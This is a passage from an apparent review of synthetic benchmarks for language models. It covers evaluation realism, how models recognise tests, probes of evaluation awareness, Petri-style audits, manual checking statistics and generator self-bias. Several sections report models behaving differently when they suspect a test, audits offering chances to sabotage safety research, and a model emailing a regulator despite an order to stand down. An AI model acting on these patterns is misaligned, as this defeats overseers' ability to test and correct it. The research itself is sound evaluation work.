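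Wording affects scores even when no language model writes the alternatives. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models on safety prompts and on rewordings with the same meaning. In 5% to 13% of cases, the rewordings led to unsafe answers that the original prompts had not produced, and in 6% to 18% they led to new refusals of harmless requests. No type of rewording was always more dangerous. Testing about three versions of a prompt found 85% of the unsafe answers found with five.

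Such changes may affect models' scores more than their rankings. In *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrote records of unsafe actions by AI agents. The three versions differed in difficulty, but the tested models ranked similarly on each. However, that benchmark tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour, which is a skill with a right answer.

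### From questions to simulated situations

Researchers have since moved towards watching what a model does in a situation. The scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) run over several turns, and some follow-up messages depend on how the model has replied. People reviewed every machine-generated scenario before it entered the test. Raters gave the scenarios 4.10 out of 5 for overall realism and 3.86 for plausibility. The plausibility score was lower partly because some scenarios imitate attacks on a model's safeguards.

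Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one model, the auditor, to write each test while the test is running. The auditor receives a short description of the behaviour to look for, then invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the tested model tries to use. Because it has to invent convincing files, web pages and error messages, it can introduce more serious flaws than an artificial tone in one question. AI companies publish findings from such audits when they release new models.

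### Layout, style and the recognition of tests

A test of behaviour is informative only if the model would act similarly in real use, and models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts with tool use. Each number is the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. On a newer collection, which still includes 12 of Perez and colleagues' items, Li and colleagues found values from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models.

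Artificial wording explains some of this. Li and colleagues took real conversations with six models, none of them tests, and had the same six models judge whether each was a test. All six judges found the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. The model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores.

Users of different models might have asked for different things, so the researchers also cut some conversations down to the user's first message and the reply. When they replaced the original reply with one from the judge, the share of variation linked to the original model fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, so the style of the replies explained more of that variation than the users' requests did.

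Sometimes the cue is much more obvious. One business task in the collection ends with a note that the final message will be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as proof that the task was a test, while GPT-5.4 classified the task as real on the grounds that ordinary work gets reviewed too.

Layout can matter more than tone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a prompt is a test. She trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on benchmark questions and real chat messages. She then tried them on real messages that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as exam-style questions, and on opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the share of prompts that the probe labelled as tests:

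| Source of the prompt | Benchmark layout | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Real users | 94.5% | 0.0% |

The probe had learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting the real messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

When Devbunova trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, it mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten user messages and recognised all the free-form benchmark prompts. She concludes that a probe can learn the difference between testing and real use when it can't rely on layout to tell them apart. But all the free-form benchmark prompts came from one dataset, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the exam-style user messages, so the probe may have learned to recognise those two sources instead.

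Other studies of internal activity face the same difficulty. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that probes could separate benchmark prompts from real ones in six open models, with values above 0.7 on the same scale as before. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no suggestion that the prompt might be a test. The benchmark prompts included school mathematics problems, which look little like ordinary chat. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that surface form alone largely predicts which prompts in such studies are tests. A probe built to contain no information about testing still reproduced much of each published score.

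All of Perez and colleagues' yes/no questions use the same template, so the layout could mark them as tests even if people had written every statement. Rewriting the statements in a more natural style would not remove that cue.

### Attempts to make tests more realistic

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such cues from 371 role-play prompts about honesty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more natural versions of each, and they used the one that a probe rated most like real use. Across six models, honest answers rose by an average of 12.6 percentage points, refusals rose by 12.8 and deceptive answers fell by 25.5. These results point against the paper's opening claim that benchmarks make models look more trustworthy than they are.

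It is doubtful that realism caused the change. One original prompt tells the model to play an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague called Emily, and to answer someone's question about her. In the rewritten version, a user who is competing with Emily for a promotion asks for advice on making her look bad. The task has changed from acting a part to advising a real person, which the model may refuse for reasons unrelated to suspecting a test. Xiong and colleagues checked all 371 rewrites by hand and judged that they preserved the original intent. The rewrites also raised the share of prompts that the probe classed as real use only from 14.8% to 26.4%, so it still classed nearly three-quarters as tests.

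A more realistic setting can make simulated versions of ordinary tasks hard to tell from real ones, but unusual tasks can still look like tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave the tested model the tools and detailed instructions of a realistic coding assistant, which Petri's auditor would otherwise make up. They recreated ordinary tasks from their own staff's work, then asked three Claude models to pick the simulation from a pair of transcripts. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. On scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the new set-up less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of comparisons, but all three models still found these scenarios more test-like than real work.

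Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, worked on the auditor's writing. For each message, the auditor drafts four versions. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and they repeat this once. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. To measure the effect, the researchers showed the tested model a whole audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time:

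| Tested model | Audit chosen, original Petri | Audit chosen, after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

In a second method, the tested model runs inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, while the auditor controls what it sees. On coding scenarios, this raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three models were not statistically significant. Combining the program with revised messages gave the highest rate for every model, but the audits were still easy to recognise.

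The revisions also changed the models' behaviour in the audits. A judge's score for worrying behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, much of GPT-5.5's score came from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios with clear wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The revised audits were gentler and more gradual and no longer produced that situation, so GPT-5.5's lower score is not evidence that it behaves better in situations that seem real. The revised audits also matched their instructions less closely, especially for GPT-5.5, where a judge's rating of the match fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

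It is hard to predict whether an unrealistic test makes a model look better or worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), also from the UK institute, points out that a model may behave badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation is real, or well because it recognises a test of its conduct. Most of the models it tested considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. Their reasoning often included statements for both views, but every model except GPT-6 Astra more often stated that the services were real. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that in Gram, a Petri-style tool for testing Gemini models, more realistic settings and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. Since both changed, the drop can't be attributed to realism alone.

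Tests can also start from real text. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe one method that adds a test prompt to the end of a recorded session, and another that has a new model continue real conversations. With the second method, models suspected a test about as often as they do in ordinary use. But recordings only cover situations that have already occurred. Souly and colleagues note that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a person or a model still has to invent those scenarios.

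## What do manual checks catch, and what do they miss?

Builders of generated benchmarks usually support them with a *manual check*, in which people read some or all of the items and judge whether they are sound. This can catch faults in a single item, such as a wrong answer. It is poorly suited to catching faults that appear only across the whole set, such as repetition or a general lack of difficulty. Checkers who read only a small sample can also miss faults they would have recognised.

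### What checkers are asked

A benchmark builder may ask checkers whether the stated answer is right, whether the item follows the guidelines, whether a careful reader could reach a different answer, and whether the text sounds natural. An item can pass one of these checks and fail another.

AutoBencher's set of questions on the probability of two *dependent* events includes one, published by Li and colleagues, about rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails on a coin. The stated answer, 0.08333, is right (1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12), so a checker who looks only at the answer will pass the question. But the roll has no effect on the coin, so the events are independent and the question does not fit the set.

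The other question asks what major advantage Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production, brought to industrial production. The stated answer is that factories needed less manpower. The Wikipedia article supports this, so a checker who compares the answer with the article will pass this item too. Someone answering without seeing the key might write "lower prices" or "higher output", which would make it obvious that the question has more than one reasonable answer.

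Naturalness matters most in tests of behaviour, where an artificial scenario can tell a model that it is in a test.

Authors, outside experts or crowdworkers may check the items. Authors know the guidelines best, but they know which model wrote the items and usually hope to use those items. Crowdworkers are cheap and have no stake in the result, but they may lack the knowledge to spot an error. For AutoBencher, crowdworkers judged the history, economics and science questions, while doctoral students in computer science judged the mathematics questions.

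### Two reading tests rewritten by GPT-4 Turbo

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA and DROP, from the same kind of Wikipedia passages. They then compared manual checks of the recreated tests with models' performance on them.

CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. Each passage comes with three edited versions. A *paraphrase edit* expresses the negation in other words, a *scope edit* changes what the negation applies to (now only the car survives), and an *affirmative edit* removes the negation. A model that understands the passage should answer the same question correctly for all four versions,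 which together form a *bundle*.

DROP tests reasoning with numbers, such as counting, sorting or subtracting. Its *compositional edits* add a step to a question. For example, a question about how many more dollars a painting fetched in 2007 than in 2008 becomes one comparing 2016 with 2007 and 2008 combined. *Temporal edits* change the order of events in the passage.

A valid CondaQA question had to be about the negated statement and something it implies. A valid DROP question had to require reasoning with numbers, and its answer could not simply be stated in the passage. Neither definition covers how hard a question should be or how much it should differ from the others.

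One author read 16 generated items for each promising prompt, and the team revised the prompt when too many were invalid. With the instructions that human crowdworkers had received, GPT-4 Turbo wrote only 4 valid questions out of 16 for CondaQA and 10 out of 16 for DROP. Prompts written from scratch produced 6 valid questions for CondaQA and 4 for DROP.

The largest gains came from generating eight questions per passage and keeping the first that passed a series of filters, each another request to a language model. For CondaQA, the filters raised the number of valid questions to 11, and then to 13 when the team added a filter to remove questions that merely restated the negation. For DROP, filters raised the number to 7, examples of different kinds of numerical reasoning raised it to 12, and a filter against questions that need outside knowledge raised it to 16 out of 16. Adding the same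 kind of examples to the CondaQA prompt cut the number of valid questions from 13 to 6, so the team removed them.

Manual checks were useful here because the author's reading identified specific faults that the team could prevent by changing the prompt. The items were easy to generate, but checking them took substantial work, with 421 questions and 926 edits evaluated across the whole process.

### How many items to check

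After the perfect score on 16 DROP questions, the same author read 115 questions from the final prompt and found that 13 (11.3%) were invalid.

A short calculation shows why this is unsurprising. If a share *f* of all items is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the fault rate is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

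If all 16 items in a sample are sound, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the fault rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 0.171, or about 17%. At the 11.3% fault rate found in the larger sample, 16 sound items in a row would occur about 15% of the time.

For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3:

| Items checked, none faulty | Upper bound on the fault rate |
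|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The number of items to check hardly depends on the size of the benchmark, unless the sample is a large part of it. To claim that fewer than 1% of items are faulty, a builder needs to check a sample of about 300 and find no faults, whether the benchmark has 5,000 items or 500,000.

The bound also assumes that the builder checks one random sample and accepts the result. Gill and colleagues instead tried many prompts and kept the ones that did best on 16 items, so some of the winners were probably lucky. Suppose a team tries ten prompts that all produce 11.3% faulty items. The chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score on 16 is about 80%. The published results fit this pattern, since validity fell in the larger sample for six of the seven kinds of item:

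| Kind of item | Valid among 16 | Valid in the larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| DROP questions | 100% | 88.7% of 115 |
| DROP compositional edits | 81% | 65.0% of 100 |
| DROP temporal edits | 88% | 86.0% of 100 |
| CondaQA questions | 81% | 72.8% of 114 |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 100% | 96.5% of 114 |
| CondaQA scope edits | 88% | 88.6% of 114 |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 100% | 98.2% of 114 |

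The remedy is to use small samples to improve the prompt and then check a fresh, larger sample once, as Gill and colleagues did. Even 115 items leave a wide margin of error. With 13 faults among them, the 95% confidence interval for the true fault rate runs from about 7% to 18%.

### A blind comparison with human-written items

A fault rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many human-written items would fail the same check. Gill and colleagues recruited 16 reviewers, all researchers or doctoral students in language processing, and asked them to imagine they were building the dataset. The reviewers saw a generated and a human-written item side by side, in random order and without being told which was which. They chose the one that better met the guidelines and marked any invalid items.

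These are the numbers of pairs behind the published percentages:

| Kind of item | Generated better | Human-written better | Equally good | Equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 11 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 10 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| CondaQA scope edits | 12 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 9 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| DROP questions | 8 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| DROP compositional edits | 6 | 11 | 14 | 1 |
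| All | 56 | 50 | 66 | 16 |

(The 9 corrects an apparent misprint. The published figure is 20.0%, but the percentages in that row add up to 100% only if it is 29.0%.)

Gill and colleagues conclude that reviewers generally preferred the generated items. Reviewers did prefer them in five of the six categories, but the split was close to even, at 56 to 50. The lead grows to 49 to 15 if we count only pairs in which both the reviewer and the author judged the generated item valid. That comparison is unfair to the human writers because it drops the faulty generated items but keeps the faulty human-written ones. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4 Turbo's items met the guidelines about as well as the originals.

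The reviewers judged only 20 of the 31 generated CondaQA questions valid, but they also accepted only 18 of the 31 human-written ones. CondaQA is a respected dataset, so the reviewers may have read the guidelines more strictly than its makers did. Without the human-written questions as a baseline, the low acceptance rate would have looked like a failure by GPT-4 Turbo.

Gill and colleagues think the generated items did well with reviewers because they were simpler and kept closely to the definitions. The human writers had interpreted the guidelines more freely and sometimes added flair. If that explanation is right, the reviewers favored a quality that can make a test easier.

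### Valid questions that were easier to answer

To compare the difficulty of the two versions, the team gave both to five models. The generated questions had no answer key, so crowdworkers supplied one. Three people answered each question, and the team kept the question if at least two gave the same answer. This took 59 crowdworkers, 1,242 answers and $1,744.

All five models scored higher on the generated DROP questions. The score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, but a numeric answer is marked either right or wrong.

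| Model | Human-written DROP | Generated DROP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions, gained 22.5 points, and the other four gained an average of 20.4, so there is no clear sign of self-bias. This fits the earlier evidence on wrong labels, since people supplied the answers here.

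The generated set has 66 questions. If the human-written sample is about as large, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of roughly eight points, so a rise of 22.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap may also exist because the human-written sample was unusually hard. On 1,000 questions from the original DROP test, GPT-4o scored 83.1, almost the same as its 84.8 on the generated questions. Gill and colleagues ruled out a high share of numerical answers as the cause of the low scores on the human-written sample, because the generated set had an even higher share. Both versions used the same passages, so the comparison is fair if the passages made the sample hard, but less fair if the human-written questions happened to be hard. The generated questions had also passed two extra filters, the author's judgement of validity and the crowdworkers' agreement, which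 probably removed some confusing questions that models would have got wrong. The DROP result is therefore good evidence that these 66 questions were easier than their counterparts, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 Turbo writes easier questions than people usually do.

On CondaQA, all five models also scored higher on the generated questions when they had only the original passage, by 6.8 points on average. With about 59 questions, the change for a single model has a standard error of nearly eight points.

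The most striking result is in the full bundles, where a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for all four passages. Llama 3.3 fell from first place to last:

| Model | Human-written, one chat | Generated, one chat | Human-written, separate chats | Generated, separate chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% | 27.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
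| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2% | 36.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.5% | 38.6% | 25.6% | 25.6% |

The generated version has 44 bundles, and the percentages imply that the human-written one has 43. Llama therefore got 22 bundles right on the human-written version (51.2%) and 16 on the generated one (36.4%). The standard error of that change is about ten percentage points, so the 15-point drop could well be due to chance. Llama also came last on the generated version by only one bundle, as Qwen got 17 right.

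The fall in Llama's score almost disappears when each question has its own chat. In the main experiment, a model answered for all four passages in one chat, where it could see the earlier passages and its own answers. With separate chats, Llama scored 27.9% on the human-written version and 27.3% on the generated one, and o3-mini came first on both. Llama's lead on the human-written bundles seems to depend on the single chat. On the whole CondaQA development set, its score falls from 48.5% to 36.2% with separate chats.

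Gill and colleagues' data do not fully support their conclusion that generated tests cannot yet replace human-written ones even for ranking models. The DROP ranking did not change, and the main reversal on CondaQA depends on a few bundles and on the chat format. Their other conclusion, that an item can satisfy the guidelines and still be easy, has better support.

### Faults that no single item has

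Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions, all clear and correctly labelled, and the answer to 90 of them is "true". Someone who always answers "true" scores 90%. A checker can read every question carefully and find nothing wrong, because the fault is the proportion of true answers across the whole test.

Manual checks can also miss repetition. The labels in GPT-4's version of SNLI held up well in a manual check, but about 7.5% of the training items contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". One person who read 300 random items would see the phrase about 22 times and might well notice the repetition. If 30 crowdworkers read ten items each, most would see it once or not at all. Even someone who noticed might not mention it, because the task was to judge labels. The workers who reported near-copies in Anthropic's behaviour tests did so in free comments.

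Gill and colleagues counted words across the whole set and found that the generated CondaQA questions were shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human-written ones. About a quarter of the generated questions had more than 20 words, compared with two-thirds of the human-written ones. The guidelines have no rule about question length, so reviewers could not have marked a question invalid for being short.

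The longer questions often require more inference. According to one passage, adult manatees lack incisors, canines and premolars. GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about whether a canine tooth could belong to an adult manatee. The human writer described the discovery of an unknown animal's skull with premolars and asked whether it could be an adult manatee's. Both questions are valid and they differ only slightly, but many such differences could make a test noticeably easier.

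Two DROP questions about an American football game differ in how much reasoning they require. The human writer asked how many more yards the last touchdown covered than the first, so a reader has to find both distances and subtract. GPT-4 Turbo's question was how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored. It looks like a counting question, but the passage nearly states the answer by describing Smith's last touchdown as "his second of the game". A checker who compared the question closely with the passage could catch this, but that is harder when there are hundreds of plausible questions to read.

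Reviewers can't determine how difficult a test is for models by reading its items, because people and models find different things hard. Gill and colleagues also suspect that their prompts made the questions easier, because they broke the task into small steps and filtered for clarity. Each revision improved the qualities the author was checking but may have worsened others.

### A check that led researchers to reject a benchmark

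Manual checks can still be enough to judge a benchmark when the faults are in the items themselves. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could help build a benchmark of antisemitic bias. The benchmark starts from a survey of 203 Jewish people about the stereotypes they encounter. Human annotators turn each written reply into short phrases, and a program inserts these into pairs of sentences, one about Jews and one about another group. A model's bias score is the share of pairs in which it gives the sentence about Jews the higher probability.

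GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted phrases from the same replies and from an earlier survey of LGBTQ+ people. The task was easier than in real use, because the program set the number of phrases to match how many the human annotators had found in each reply. The researchers then reviewed every phrase and sorted it by the kind of error.

Fewer than half of the phrases GPT-3.5 Turbo produced from the survey replies were usable without changes, and about a fifth needed only grammatical repair. Nearly 20% of the phrases from the Jewish survey and 31% from the LGBTQ+ survey expressed a stereotype that was not in the reply. Another 3% from the Jewish survey and 6% from the LGBTQ+ survey stated the opposite of what the respondent had written. For instance, some lesbian respondents had reported being catcalled, and the model produced "Lesbians catcall others".

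Reviewers needed the original replies to catch many of the invented phrases. These phrases were real stereotypes, such as "are greedy", so they would have looked fine in a finished sentence even though the respondent had not mentioned them. Automatically measuring similarity to the human annotators' phrases could not replace this check, because a statement with the opposite meaning shares most of its words with the correct one.

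Because the researchers read all the phrases, they also noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo kept using a few stock phrases, including in replies where the phrase happened to be correct. Some of its correct answers may therefore have been lucky, and many different experiences were reduced to the same few test items.

Felkner and colleagues then scored 20 language models on both versions of each benchmark. The human-based scores explained 73% of the variation in the GPT-based scores for the Jewish survey (R² = 0.73), but only 14% for the LGBTQ+ survey. The researchers judged the quality unacceptable and therefore advised against using language models for this work. The error rates may not apply to newer models, and the review doesn't give a comparable rate for human annotators.

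### A check for bias that remained a proposal

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalProbe 2024, a benchmark that tests reasoning about cause and effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an easy and a hard version, each with 3,461 questions, from BBC and Guardian articles published in early 2024.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have passed on its own biases, that it may favour certain types of question or answer, and that the English sources may add a Western slant. They propose "a thorough human review" for these biases as one remedy, but don't report having done one.

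To check validity, the researchers reviewed all the items and removed the problematic ones. They then recruited volunteers with at least a master's degree and had three of them answer each of 260 randomly chosen questions from the hard version. At least two of the three matched the answer key on 232 questions (89.2%).

Twenty-eight questions failed after the authors had already read the whole set. Some of these failures could be the volunteers' mistakes. If each volunteer independently got 10% of sound questions wrong, two or more of the three would be wrong on about 2.8% of questions, or 7 of 260. Mistakes cluster on hard questions, so volunteers may have caused more than 7 failures, but faulty questions probably account for some of the rest. If questions fail at the same rate throughout the hard version, about 370 would fail, with a 95% interval of roughly 260 to 520.

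The true figure may be higher still because of how Chi and colleagues chose the volunteers. Candidates first had to match the key on at least 80% of 20 questions from the same test, and three of the 17 failed. This screening removes careless people, but also people who disagree with the key for good reasons.

The failed questions had little effect on the results. On the 232 questions that passed, Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3%, up from 69.2% on the full hard version, and Llama 2 scored 54.7%, down from 56.5%. The four models' ranking did not change. The manual check does not detect the biases that the appendix lists, because volunteers who answer questions one at a time cannot tell whether GPT-3.5 Turbo asks the same type of question too often.

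### New questions on the same topics

Li and colleagues had people check AutoBencher in two ways. In the first, checkers judged whether the stated answers were right, and accepted 97.0% in mathematics, 96.7% in economics, 93.3% in science and 92.8% in history.

For the three factual subjects, GPT-4 Turbo selected the paragraph of the Wikipedia article that seemed to answer the question, and the crowdworkers judged the answer against it. They saw the full article only if the paragraph did not contain the answer. This saved a lot of reading, but the model that wrote the answer also selected the evidence for it. If GPT-4 Turbo had misread a sentence or missed a qualification elsewhere in the article, the workers might never have seen the problem.

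Crowdworkers also rated the importance of the economics questions on a scale from 0 to 4. AutoBencher's questions averaged 2.11 and MMLU's 1.87, but a larger share of AutoBencher's were trivial. The workers gave the lowest rating to 10% of AutoBencher's questions, compared with 2% of MMLU's.

The second study asked people to write instead of judge. AutoBencher had reported surprising weaknesses, such as Gemini Pro's poor results on Fordism and on the Permian extinction, the most severe mass extinction known. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the topics were responsible or something about GPT-4 Turbo's questions. To find out, they used the questions that crowdworkers with access to Wikipedia had written on the same topics, which also served as evidence on self-bias. These are some of the resulting ranks among 17 models:

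| Model and subject | Rank on existing tests | Rank on AutoBencher's questions | Rank on people's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, economics | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini Pro, history | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini Pro, science | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| OpenChat 3.5, economics | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, history | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Most of the surprising results for individual models disappeared on the human-written sets. Gemini Pro's weakness on Fordism appeared again, but its weaknesses in history and science did not, and neither did the unexpected strengths of OpenChat 3.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Li and colleagues correctly stress that the human-written sets still produced more unusual rankings, on average, than existing tests did.

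The unusual rankings could be due to chance. AutoBencher selects topics for having such rankings, so some will be flukes, and about 50 questions per topic are too few to determine a model's rank precisely. Alternatively, GPT-4 Turbo's questions may have covered details that particular models happened not to know. Checking the answers could not have revealed the problem or shown which explanation was right, because the answer key could be correct in either case.

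The human-written questions were also easier here, the reverse of what Gill and colleagues found. The best model got 32% of AutoBencher's economics questions wrong, compared with 13% of the human-written ones. GPT-4 Turbo's questions include obscure details from the articles, such as a carbon isotope ratio. Generated questions are therefore not always easier, and their difficulty depends largely on what the builder asks for.

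### Do reviewers defer to fluent text?

Language models write smoothly and sound confident even when they are wrong, so a reviewer might accept a faulty item because it reads well. None of these studies directly measured whether this happens, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The author found that 17 of GPT-4 Turbo's 32 compositional edits for DROP added a reasoning step, while the outside reviewers accepted 25. This was probably not deference to the model, because the reviewers also accepted 27 of 32 human-written edits. On CondaQA, the reviewers were stricter than the author, accepting 90 of 124 generated items to the author's 108. The reviewers did not know which items were generated, so a belief that models are reliable or unreliable is unlikely to have influenced them. They could still have favored clear, simple writing, because they could see the style of each item.

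Reviewers may miss more errors when they see the model's answer before forming their own. In *BEADS*, Raza, Rahman and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4 label 50,000 texts for bias, toxicity and sentiment, and 12 experts then reviewed the labels. If the experts shared the work equally, each reviewed more than 4,000 texts, which would take about 70 hours at one minute per text. The experts had guidelines, training sessions and a procedure for disputed cases, but Raza and colleagues do not report how often they changed a label. A low rate could mean that GPT-4 was accurate or that the experts tended to accept its labels.

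Independent answering avoids this ambiguity, because a person who has not seen the model's answer cannot defer to it. It also finds questions with more than one reasonable answer. Gill and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on an answer to 59 generated CondaQA questions when they read the original passage. For 15 of the 59, they did not agree on an answer for at least one edited version of the passage, although an author had already judged the question and all the edits valid. Some of the disagreement may be due to carelessness, but it suggests that readers can miss a lot when they judge an item instead of trying to answer it.

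Having several people answer each question without seeing the model's answer costs more, and it works only for questions they can answer. If reviewers have to see the model's answer, the builder can plant errors to measure how closely they read. Suppose the builder adds 50 items with deliberately wrong answers and the reviewers catch 35, or 70%. If they also reject 5% of the ordinary items, all correctly, the true fault rate is closer to 0.05 / 0.70 = 7.1%. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. To make them similarly hard, the builder could use wrong answers that a language model gave, along with its fluent explanations.

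## Which audits work without reading every item?

Some audits use programs to examine a whole benchmark instead of having people read it. The partial-input test, for example, looks for words that reveal the answer. A builder can also replace the generator, compare the items statistically with human-written ones, or use a small set of human labels to correct the scores.

### Replacing the generator

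In a *generator swap*, the builder has a different model write the test, keeps everything else the same and reruns the systems. If a model ranks lower on the new test than on the one it wrote, the drop is probably due to self-bias.

*RankJudge*, a test of model judges from May 2026, includes a swap of this kind. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, one of which has a flaw in a single turn, such as an invented answer or an unnecessary refusal. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw, out of seven. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations from instructions that specified the flaw, so the answer key existed before any judge saw them. GPT-5.5 also checked the pairs and rejected those that lacked the specified flaw or contained others.

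The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, using the same pool of documents, instructions and checks. Of 150 pairs, 131 passed the checks and 107 were informative enough to use. Three of the 21 judges ranked as follows:

| Judge | Rank when GPT-5.5 wrote the test | Rank when Opus 4.7 wrote the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

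Relative to the other 19 judges, GPT-5.5 fell four places and Opus rose seven. Each generator moved one further place because Opus overtook GPT-5.5.

The generator wrote both conversations in each pair, so a simple preference for its own writing can't explain its advantage here. Perhaps a model has its own idea of what counts as a given flaw, such as an evasive answer, and uses that idea both to write the flaw and to find it.

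The second set is weaker evidence than the first. The researchers had read 120 of the original pairs and found 17 of them ambiguous or faulty, but nobody audited the pairs that Opus wrote. The second set is also smaller, with 107 pairs instead of 652. GPT-5.5's rating had a 95% interval of ±65 Elo points on the first set, and the interval would be about two and a half times as wide on the second. GPT-5.5 had led the third-ranked judge by 143 points, so chance could explain some of its fall. Chance is less likely to explain the rise of Opus, which passed seven of the eight judges that had been 61 to 214 points ahead of it.

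Swapping the generator can't show which version of the test is right, since each may favour the model that wrote it. GPT-5.5 apparently still checked the second set, so it may have kept some advantage there.

### How overall agreement can hide a biased rank

Kendall's tau can stay high even when one system moves a long way. The 21 judges form 210 pairs. If GPT-5.5's five-place fall had been the only change, five pairs would have changed order:

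tau = 1 − 2 × 5/210 = 0.95

Someone choosing between GPT-5.5 and any of the five judges that overtook it would get a different answer from each test, even though the overall agreement looks excellent.

With both generators included, the actual tau was 0.810, meaning 20 of the 210 pairs changed order. Without the generators it was 0.906, or 8 of 171 pairs. So 31% of the pairs that included a generator changed order, compared with 5% of the rest. Some of the eight changes among the other pairs may be due to chance, because several judges had nearly equal ratings. A swap is therefore most useful if the builder reports the generators' ranks separately from the overall agreement.

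*EpiQAL* (2026), a set of questions about epidemiology, reports replacing its question generator, Qwen3-30B, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 50 articles for each of its three parts. When models from both generators' families were excluded, the Spearman correlations between the old and new model rankings were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00. The remaining models mostly kept their order, but this comparison can't show whether either generator had an advantage on its own questions.

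A builder can also replace one part of a test and add a control. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) scores open-ended answers in Khmer against reference answers that several models wrote. When the researchers replaced one model family's references with those of an outside family, the score of the model that had written the originals fell by about 0.03 to 0.05. Replacing another family's references changed scores by less than 0.01, so the drop was not a general effect of changing references. Scores also fell for related models that had written no references, most clearly in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The leaderboard excludes each model's own references when scoring it, but a model could still benefit from references written by a related model.

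### Tests with several generators

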